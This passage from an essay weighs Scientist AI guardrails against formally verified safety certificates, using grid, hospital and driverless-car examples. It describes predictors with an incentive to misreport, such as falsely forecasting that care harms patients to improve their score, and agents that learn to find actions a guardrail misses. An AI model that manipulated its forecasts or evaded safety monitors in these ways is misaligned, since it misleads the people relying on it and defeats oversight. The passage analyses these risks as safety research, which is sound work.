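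Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention, so the system should publish a number q only if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here Q is the Predictor's probability that y is true given the context x, and "do" marks something the system brings about rather than observes. They suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, so that the training data include examples of this effect.

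This gives the Predictor a clear target to learn, because the question "What will happen if we publish 40 per cent?" has a definite answer under the posterior. Consequence-invariance is also meant to remove any incentive to publish a number because it would make the world easier to predict.

But the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose a forecast of a power shortage makes car owners rush to charge before the power goes off. If the published figure is below 50 per cent, few of them bother and the chance of a shortage is 10 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or more, the rush raises the chance to 80 per cent. A published forecast of either 10 or 80 per cent would therefore be correct. The software around the Predictor has to choose between them, and Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer forecast.

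The equation can also have no solution, and I think this case is more worrying than the paper suggests.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. Neither figure is a correct forecast for these patients, because predicting 90 per cent triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20 per cent, and predicting 20 per cent means they don't get it, so the risk stays at 90 per cent.

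When no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing one that comes close to minimising the gap between the forecast and the result. In the intensive-care unit, that forecast is exactly 70 per cent. The patients then get no extra care and 90 per cent of them die, a gap of 20 points. Any higher forecast would save most of them but leave a gap of more than 50 points. The guardrail might not block the 70 per cent forecast, because publishing it adds no risk if withholding it also means no extra care. Hudson points out that a predictor optimising only for its accuracy would also choose 70 per cent. So a rule for choosing forecasts can produce the worst outcome even if the Predictor is entirely honest.

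The hospital can avoid this by asking for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Honest forecasts would be 20 per cent with the care and 90 per cent without it, and the doctors would give the care. Hudson shows that this is risky with a predictor that training has rewarded for accuracy. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 if the patient gets extra care and 0.09 if they don't, so it can improve its expected score by falsely forecasting that the care would do harm. Scientist AI's training is meant to exclude this incentive, so conditional questions suit it well.

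The incentive could still return from outside training. Hudson lists economic competition as one way predictors could come to influence outcomes. If hospitals keep buying whichever predictor has the best record, they will favour those that steer patients towards predictable results. Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other. An outcome that is easier to predict then helps them all equally, so none gains by bringing it about. Hudson proves this for predictors that all know the true probabilities, and tests it only in a toy environment.

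Neither approach specifies how people will react to a forecast. The Predictor in the shortage example needed this information, namely that each extra point in the forecast cuts the risk by half a point. If people have never seen such forecasts, a predictor has to infer their reaction from how they responded to other warnings.

### Predicting averages

The evidence on predicting people, like the evidence on forecasting, comes from ordinary language models. A common method is to give a model a person's details, such as age, income and politics, and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. The results can match real averages well. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3, given the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey, gave answers that correlated with the human answers at between 0.90 and 0.94.

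The spread of answers is often much less realistic. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a working paper by Dalloul and Pfeifer, who compared five language models with major surveys of economic expectations. The models' average inflation forecast was within a percentage point of the human average. But between 44 and 70 per cent of human respondents gave answers more than three points away from the most common answer, while almost none of the simulated respondents did.

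This kind of error could ruin a forecast about cold homes. Suppose the average home is at 18 °C, temperatures follow a bell curve, and the harm is a home below 16 °C. If the standard deviation is 2 °C, about 159,000 homes in every million are too cold. A model that gets the average right but gives a standard deviation of 0.5 °C predicts about 32 in every million. For the car chargers, the same error would probably exaggerate the danger. A model in which all owners respond to the same discount would predict that a million chargers start together, even though some owners would want a bigger discount and others would never bother.

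Simulations can also misrepresent some groups more than others. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic surveys estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of that report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. A regulator who used simulated respondents to find out which households a tariff would hurt could easily protect the wrong ones.

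Repeating the simulation doesn't reveal such errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing the human ones.

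Elections test synthetic polls against real behaviour. In 14 American Senate races in 2026, synthetic polls missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points (root mean square), somewhat more than the 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Verasight sells real surveys, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample.

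### Predicting individuals

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, the most ambitious model of individual choice. The researchers made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on the results of 160 psychology experiments, written out in ordinary language. The results cover more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers trained the model on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest.

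Centaur predicted the choices of these new people better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models, which is roughly like giving the choice a person made a probability of 64 per cent instead of 57 per cent. This is a solid improvement, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about what any one person will do next.

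Some of that uncertainty may be impossible to remove. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data and found that size made very little difference to predictions about new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. The models seemed close to the limit of their accuracy, perhaps because people's choices are partly random, although Oh and Gobet say the training method might also be limiting them.

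Models like Centaur do use the content of a task to predict people's choices. Critics had suggested that they mostly copy patterns in a person's earlier choices and make little use of the task. Oh and Gobet tested this by hiding from the models what participants saw and what feedback they received, while leaving their choices visible. This removed about 76 per cent of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance.

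A harder test is to let the model run without human choices to correct it. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this matters with a game in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds reverse halfway through. A model that always predicts "the same choice as last time" is right on most turns, because people rarely switch. But if it plays the game itself, it never switches, even after the odds reverse.

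In their version, the better option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time for the first 50 turns and 20 per cent after that. Centaur predicted the next choice better than the original Llama model did, but it adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never changed its choice. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. In a second task, which used human data, people explored more when they had more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same task and found that its total reward and how much it explored were similar to people's. The two teams measured different things, and different patterns of choices can produce similar total rewards.

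An engineer planning for next winter has the same problem as the model that plays alone. No real choices from next January are available to correct the forecast, so an error about the first cold week carries over into the second. Good next-choice predictions would be more useful to a runtime monitor, which could update the forecast after comparing it with each evening's charging.

### Predicting responses to a new policy

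New situations are the most important test for both designs, because a tariff or a controller changes the conditions that people face. Binz and colleagues report some encouraging results for Centaur, which still beat a specialised model when they replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a choice between two. It also improved on Llama in a test of logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately left out of the training data.

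Other results are less encouraging. Namazova and colleagues tried Centaur on a card-sorting test outside its training data, in which the rule changes without warning. It made far more errors than people do, including sticking to the old rule, and did worse than a specialised model. Oh and Gobet tested their 14 models on 18 experiments of kinds absent from the training data. All the models had beaten the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. Larger models did clearly better on the new experiments, and the largest had only 14 billion parameters, so today's best systems might do better still. For now, Oh and Gobet regard such models as unvalidated outside the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

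Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, since it contains no account of how people reach decisions. If that's right, the Lucas critique applies directly to Centaur. Scientist AI is supposed to do better by looking for causes, but it would still have to find the right causes in data that mostly describe old policies.

Simulated opinion surveys show a similar weakness with unfamiliar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, also published by Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as large as 12.8 points. Newer models and more data didn't help. A question about a tariff that no country has tried would be more like the newer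 questions.

How much people respond to a rise in electricity prices can depend heavily on what they know about their own use. In a randomised trial in Connecticut, Katrina Jessoe and David Rapson told two groups of households about temporary price rises and gave the second group a display of their electricity use as well. Their 2014 paper, *Knowledge Is (Less) Power*, reports that the first group cut its use by 0 to 7 per cent and the second by 8 to 22 per cent. A model that included the price but not the display could misjudge the reduction by a factor of three.

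In a trial with a Sacramento utility, published in 2021 as *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour*, Meredith Fowlie, Catherine Wolfram and colleagues studied how the method of enrolment affects customers' response to higher peak prices. About 20 per cent of customers joined the plan when they had to sign up, but more than 90 per cent stayed on it when the utility enrolled them automatically. The customers who stayed only because of the default also cut their peak use, but by less than the volunteers, so estimates based only on volunteers would exaggerate the average response to a compulsory tariff.

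Trials like these give both designs what they most need, which is measurements of what a policy causes for Scientist AI and an evidence-based range of responses for the verifier. But a small trial can't show all the effects of the whole country joining. A thousand cars can show how many owners set a timer for midnight, but they add at most 7 MW, which is too little to affect the grid. If a million owners set their timers for midnight, power at that hour stops being cheap, the supplier changes the price, and the owners change their timers again.

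The operator could therefore expand the discount in stages. The existing certificate holds for up to about 250,000 cars on the discount, even if every charger starts at the same instant, as long as no power station fails at that moment. During that stage, nobody has to trust a prediction about the owners, and the operator can measure how they behave before deciding how large a battery the next stage needs.

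## Events that the model does not contain

The first stage of the midnight discount was safe only if no power station failed while the cars were starting to charge. Every certificate and every forecast leaves out some events like this. When one happens, the two designs go wrong in different ways.

If the grid loses 2.4 GW, the battery's certificate for shortfalls up to 1.8 GW is still correct, as the water tank's proof was when the pipe burst, but it no longer applies to the grid. The verifier can't detect this because it checks only the model.

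The Predictor's failures are harder to see than a certificate's, because people can read a certificate's assumptions and ask whether they still hold. The Predictor returns a probability even when none of its hypotheses fits the situation, and that probability looks the same as one from a good fit.

### How quickly a guarantee wears out

The bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long to trust a certificate. Here ε is the largest chance that the model goes wrong at any one step, and n is the number of steps. If ε is 0.0001 and each step takes one second, the bound is about 0.99 after 100 seconds, 0.90 after 1,000 and 0.37 after 10,000.

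The real chance that the model stays right can be much higher, because errors in a model tend to come in spells. Suppose the model is wrong for one second in 10,000 on average, but only during rare storms that last 1,000 seconds each. Such a storm starts about once in 10 million seconds, so the model has about a 99.9 per cent chance of being right for the next 10,000 seconds. The share of time the model is wrong can make these spells seem far more frequent than they are, so engineers should estimate how often they start.

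Nobody can measure ε directly. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it is 0.01, the assurance over 100 steps falls from 99 to about 96 per cent, and most of the remaining risk comes from uncertainty about ε. Scientist AI could estimate ε, but its estimate would be unreliable if all its hypotheses were false.

### Confidence in a false model

Suppose engineers want to know how often a relay fails in a storm. They consider two models, with failure rates of 1 and 20 per cent, and give them equal priors. The true rate is 5 per cent. After 100 storms with five failures, the odds are about 190 to 1 in favour of the 1 per cent model, and the average forecast is 1.1 per cent. After 200 storms with ten failures, the odds are about 37,000 to 1, and the forecast is almost exactly 1 per cent. The additional data has made the engineers more confident in an estimate that is only a fifth of the true rate.

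This happens because Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other. Comparing the favoured model with the record would reveal the mistake, since a relay that fails in 1 per cent of storms has only about a 1 in 300 chance of failing five or more times in 100 storms. But this check requires recorded failures, and there may be none for the rarest accidents.

In the relay example, the posterior at least settles on the candidate that fits the data better. This doesn't always happen, though statisticians often assume it does. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) built a simple counterexample in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

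In the experiment, a fair coin determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both zero. The candidate models were curves of increasing complexity that all assumed equally large noise everywhere. All of them were false, because half of the points had no noise. The best candidate was the flat line y = 0, which predicts the right average for every x, and it started with a substantial prior.

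With 100 points, the Bayesian average was a wavy curve that predicted badly. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex curves, further from the flat line. The points at exactly zero caused these errors, even though they lay on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left them out, the same method worked very well.

Roughly, the wavy curves in a mixture can agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, so the mixture imitates noise that varies from place to place, which no single candidate can do. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, even though its predictions of y are worse.

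Grünwald and van Ommen fix this by making each observation count for less. They raise the probability of the data under each model to a power between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their method sets the rate from the data. In this example the rate was about 0.4, and the method predicted well.

Scientist AI might avoid this problem, because its designers allow hypotheses of any length and a model with varying noise can be stated briefly. The network would still have to find that model. Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether the problem arises in real data needs further study. Grid records would be a good place to look, because they mix long calm periods with short violent ones.

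### The power cut of 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a high-voltage line in Cambridgeshire. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, which is routine. Ofgem also traced how the grid lost about twice as much power as its operator had prepared for.

| Time after the strike | What happened | Total generation lost |
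|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | The Hornsea 1 wind farm cut its output by 737 MW, a 244 MW steam turbine at Little Barford power station stopped, and about 150 MW of small generators disconnected | Over 1,130 MW |
| Soon afterwards | The frequency fell so fast that another 350 to 430 MW of small generators disconnected | About 1,500 MW |
| 25 to 45 seconds | The frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz and recovered to 49.2 Hz | About 1,500 MW |
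| About a minute | A 210 MW gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, and about 200 MW of small generators disconnected as the frequency reached 49 Hz | At least 1,990 MW |

The frequency then fell below 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment cut off 1.15 million customers. The frequency was back at 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

The operator had enough backup power to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, slightly more than the largest single loss it had to prepare for, 969 MW. The security standard did not require it to cover two large generators failing almost together. A certificate with a disturbance bound of 1,000 MW would have satisfied the standard, and its proof would have remained correct after the power cut.

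Some of what went wrong was foreseeable. Simulations by Hornsea's owner and its equipment manufacturer had shown control problems at the wind farm's full planned output of 1,200 MW, but not at the 799 MW it was producing that afternoon. The owner planned to install a software fix on 13 August, four days after the failure, and had not discussed the problem with the grid operator. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes before the lightning, without reducing the output.

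The operator also knew that small generators could disconnect after a fault. Ofgem found that a different fault that day, on one pair of lines, would have led to a loss of at least 1,600 MW. A critic like Scientist AI, with access to the simulations and the generators' settings, might well have listed both dangers. It would have been much less likely to list the failure at Little Barford, where three speed sensors on the steam turbine disagreed and Ofgem could not establish why.

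The accident also shows a structural mistake in the battery's world model, which treats the shortfall as an external input. In 2019, the falling frequency itself caused more generators to disconnect. Suppose the grid in the battery example has 0.43 GW of small generators that disconnect if the frequency falls faster than 0.125 Hz per second. Any sudden loss above 0.6 GW would disconnect them. Their 0.43 GW then counts towards the 1.8 GW bound, so the certificate covers the sudden failure of large power stations only up to 1.37 GW. Engineers could easily add this effect to the model, but only if they knew the small generators' disconnection settings.

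Backup providers that had to respond within ten seconds also delivered 17 per cent less power than they should have. Ofgem doubts that full delivery would have prevented the disconnections, but a proof that relied on full delivery would have been wrong about the controller as well as the disturbance.

### Driverless cars in a closed lane

A driverless car is an engineered system, and its makers can describe its brakes and steering precisely. But they don't control the road, which a construction crew can change overnight. Waymo, which runs America's largest driverless taxi service, had repeated trouble with such changes in 2026.

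The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 11 April a Waymo car in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and that this happened five more times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo restricted driving again and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 cars for a software change.

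The problem came back on 5 November, when three cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the driverless operation "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

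Overall, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own comparisons. Waymo also says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Driverless cars can have a good average safety record and still be dangerous at road closures. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure, and that a driverless car there is 1,000 times as likely to injure somebody as a human driver is on an average mile. Closures would then raise the cars' overall injury rate by only 1 per cent of the human rate. An average over millions of miles is therefore very weak evidence about how safe the cars are at closures.

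The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Unlike human drivers, cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so one gap in a world model can put a whole fleet at risk at once.

Waymo offered rides on these freeways, so they were presumably within its operational design domain. A closure takes a stretch of road out of that domain, and a car that fails to recognise the cones cannot detect that it has left. According to the recall report to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards and/or failed to recognise the construction zone.

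In the driverless-car example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification is a rulebook that ranks its rules. If the world model included road closures, a verifier could find cases in which a car enters a closed road because another rule ranks higher. But it could not deal with a car that mistakes the closure for open road, because the rule about closures would never take effect, however high it ranked.

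### What can catch a surprise in time

A runtime monitor helps only if people or machines have enough time to respond. In the battery example, a sudden loss of 2.4 GW makes the grid frequency fall at 0.5 Hz per second, faster than it would after any loss the certificate covers. A monitor could detect this almost at once, but the frequency leaves its permitted band in just under two seconds, so only an automatic backup could act in time.

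The power cut in 2019 allowed more time. A monitor could have detected within a second or so that losses had exceeded the 1,000 MW bound, about a minute before the automatic disconnections. At that point, the two gas turbines at Little Barford that later stopped were still producing a total of 397 MW. Switching off about 57,000 car chargers of 7 kW each would have offset their loss and might have prevented the power cut.

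Driverless cars need a monitor that does not rely on the same cameras as the driving software. The construction zones in Phoenix were planned in advance, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. A monitor could have compared each route with the road authority's list of closures hours before the trip. That list would not have included the police traffic break, which the car had to recognise within seconds.

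Monitors also raise false alarms. One that checks every second and is wrong once in 100,000 checks will interrupt the system almost daily. This is a minor nuisance if it pauses some car chargers, but a serious danger if it stops a car in a freeway lane.

Backup controllers work best when they need very little information. The equipment that disconnected customers in 2019 needed only the local frequency, not the cause of its fall. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by a joint committee of government, regulator and industry, describes this disconnection as the first of nine stages of automatic protection. It operated within 200 milliseconds of the frequency reaching 48.8 Hz.

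Even so, this backup depended on outdated assumptions about the grid. It cut off 892 MW of demand, but demand on the national network fell by only 350 MW because about 550 MW of small generators was lost at the same time. The backup disconnected two hospitals and Newcastle airport, among other customers. Some companies that were supposed to supply extra power also lost their connection.

Trains had their own backup, which shut them down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. This protected their equipment but stranded passengers. A technician had to restart 22 of the trains, and the railways cancelled 371 services. The safest state for a system can harm the people who depend on it, so a backup's specification needs to cover those people too.

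Another option is to certify a system for a short period and renew the certificate only after a new check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this also makes verification easier, because the proof covers less time. But a short period does little unless the checks catch broken assumptions. With ε at 0.0001, a hundred periods of 100 steps are still 10,000 steps, and the chance of getting through them all is 37 per cent. If the checks catch nine in ten broken assumptions before they cause harm, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

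Short periods also let engineers update the assumptions as the weather changes. Britain's grid operator already does something similar. According to Ofgem, it prepares for the loss of small generators as well as large ones only when the risk is higher, as in a lightning storm, or when the cost is low enough. Scientist AI could forecast the risk for each coming hour, and engineers could choose the disturbance bound to match. This would help with storms, planned roadworks, and gradual changes in how drivers behave around driverless cars, but it would be too slow for a turbine that fails without warning.

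Abstention by the Predictor suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to introduce a tariff. Once a car is moving or the frequency is falling, doing nothing is risky, and Bengio and colleagues say that agents then need a cautious default action. After more than a dozen of its cars had entered construction zones, Waymo paused freeway rides but kept operating on city streets, which was a form of abstention.

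The Predictor also has to be uncertain before it can abstain. In the relay example, one false model held 99.5 per cent of the posterior, so there was almost no disagreement to prompt an abstention. Bengio and colleagues expect confident errors to become rare with more training, but not to disappear. They compare these errors to the failures of established scientific theories when experiments reach untested conditions. An operator would most want the Predictor to abstain in such conditions.

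### Can proofs cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to use. Even with such rules, he argues, models and starting data accurate enough to prove much would be very hard to obtain. He adds that engineers have known this for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed it.

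The 2019 power cut supports his point about data more than his point about rules. Engineers understood the physics of the falling frequency, but they lacked information about some 25 GW of small generators, whose output the operator could not see in real time. Ofgem suspected that manufacturers had built in settings that the generators' owners didn't know about.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the rules of today's physics are accurate enough in many domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This seems right for a battery or a water tank, but it doesn't provide the missing data.

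One of their replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. That works for doubts somebody has thought of, such as a 2 per cent chance that a sensor is wrong, but it would not have helped with a wind farm that everyone expected to keep running.

Another, less convincing reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be using a good world model, so good models must be possible. Such an AI would need only one plan that works, and it could correct its mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's model might also be impossible for humans to audit.

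Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. The two accidents support this. The grid operator had prepared for a loss of 1,000 MW, so investigators could compare that figure with the 1,990 MW actually lost and identify which generators made up the difference. The Waymo recall report, by contrast, does not make clear whether the cars misjudged the closures or failed to recognise them.

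Engineers have also made structures much safer without complete rules. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut failures to under 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge designers don't know every flaw in the steel, so they allow a safety margin. This is good evidence that imperfect models can save lives, although a low failure rate doesn't prove that a bridge is safe.

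Some advocates accept most of Dickson's specific points but think past experience is a poor guide, because AI will make both attackers and mathematical tools much more powerful. Better tools would make proofs easier to find, but somebody would still have to measure a hidden setting inside a generator or ask about it.

Sceptics and advocates of formal verification disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification and values a mix of approaches, but that many papers claim too much for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mix, and suggest starting with modest targets such as a remote off-switch or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof can show that the synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list, but not whether a sequence missing from the list is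 dangerous, which is a question about biology.

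## Whether the limits add up or offset each other

A safe DNA synthesiser needs both a proof about the machine and a judgement about biology, and its safety depends on how engineers connect them. If the proof relies on the judgement, an error in either can let a dangerous sequence through. If engineers instead make them separate checks, either of which can block an order, a dangerous sequence gets through only when both fail. Engineers face the same choice whenever they combine a verifier with Scientist AI.

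### When the verifier relies on the predictor's model

In the simplest arrangement, Scientist AI supplies the world model and the verifier checks a controller against it. Suppose the certificate allows a failure probability of 0.000001, and the model has a probability of 0.01 of being inadequate, meaning that it leaves out or misjudges something that matters to the specification. If the controller always fails when the model is inadequate, the total risk is

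0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001

Making the certificate more precise then barely lowers the total. A verifier a thousand times better would reduce the total by about 0.000001, while halving the chance of an inadequate model would roughly halve it. An inadequate model won't always cause a failure, but even if it does so only one time in ten, the risk is about 0.001, a thousand times the figure on the certificate.

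Engineers could try to bring the model up to the certificate's standard by testing its predictions. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one prediction in a million is seriously wrong, they would need to test about three million independent predictions and find no serious errors. They could perhaps test that many predictions about a pump, but not about hospital closures.

This arrangement can still reduce risk. If the engineers' own model has a 5 per cent chance of being inadequate, switching to the predictor's model cuts the worst-case total risk from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. But all of that reduction comes from the better model, and people who see "one in a million" on the certificate may well expect a much larger one.

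The figure of 0.01 also leaves out "false treasures", the plans that score well only because the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right about 990 of 1,000 plans and badly wrong about the other ten, and its errors make those ten look best. A plan picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being one of the ten, but a planner that picks the best-looking plan will always choose one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for safety specifications. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a strong planner is trying to satisfy it.

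### When each can block an action by itself

In the second arrangement, the predictor and a certified guard check every proposed action separately, and either can block it. Nuclear power stations have similar protection systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from Sizewell B in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so the safety case required only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that someone might plausibly claim its design has no faults.

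Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never has a critical failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a real channel is perfect, but assessors can put a probability on it. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, which is an occasion when the system has to act, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Their result is

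probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB

The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect doesn't vary between demands. So if pA and pB are known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect doesn't change the chance that the complex one fails on this demand, and under the pessimistic assumption the probability that the system fails is pA × pB.

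Here Scientist AI's guardrail would be the complex channel, the certified guard would be the simple one, and a dangerous action would be a demand. If the guardrail misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and the guard is imperfect with probability 0.01, the probability that a given dangerous action gets past both is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

This result depends on three demanding conditions. Each channel must be able to make the system safe without the other, the two must share as little equipment as possible, and the guard must cover the same harms as the guardrail. For example, a guard that checks only the grid's frequency won't prevent a tariff that leaves homes cold, however good its proof is.

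The guard also has to be perfect against the real dangers. A valid proof doesn't establish that, because its specification or world model could be wrong. The probability of 0.01 has to include the chance of those errors. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple channel that engineers have analysed very thoroughly.

The complex channel's failure rate has to be measured in tests that resemble real use. If an AI agent learned to find actions the guardrail misses, the real failure rate would be much higher than the measured one. If the agent always succeeded, pA would be 1, the bound would rise to 0.01, and only the guard would still provide protection.

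In practice, assessors don't know pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If the complex channel fails a test, they may wonder whether the developers understood what either channel was for. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes of failure common to both channels. With C at 0.00001, the total is about 0.00002. Improving both channels until pA and pB are each 0.0001 would shrink their product to 0.00000001, but C would keep the total at about 0.00001. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends never claiming a value below 0.00001 for common causes.

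Later work tries to avoid putting all of these doubts into one number. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo study how assessors can combine uncertain beliefs about the two channels. One of their results is that assessors can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 0.0001 can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels, which may fail, but only extremely rarely.

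Littlewood and Rushby give a real example of a common cause. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system selected whichever one it rated healthier. The selected computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning system ignored that alarm unless both computers had failed. Both the control and the warning failed because the designers were mistaken about what made a computer healthy.

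Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have suppressed the alarm to avoid false warnings. A second channel adds its own false alarms, which can cancel its benefit. Suppose a controller proposes 100,000 actions a year, of which ten are dangerous. The guardrail alone lets through an average of 0.01 dangerous actions a year, and adding the guard cuts this to 0.0001. But if the guard also blocks one safe action in 10,000, it interrupts the controller about ten times a year. If each interruption has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, as it might for a car in a freeway lane, that adds 0.01 accidents a year. The total is 0.0101, slightly worse than with the guardrail alone.

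### Whether separately built checks fail separately

Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, and their failures are independent, the pair fails at most once in n² times. Independence is hard to achieve in software, so using two predictors from different developers may not be an adequate substitute for the proof.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, 9 at one and 18 at the other, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further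 random tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

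Several students made the same mistakes. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from both universities shared faults, as did the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group.

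One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together once in a million. Even if they fail independently on the hard inputs, they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Rushby's result avoids this problem because a perfect guard handles the hard inputs too.

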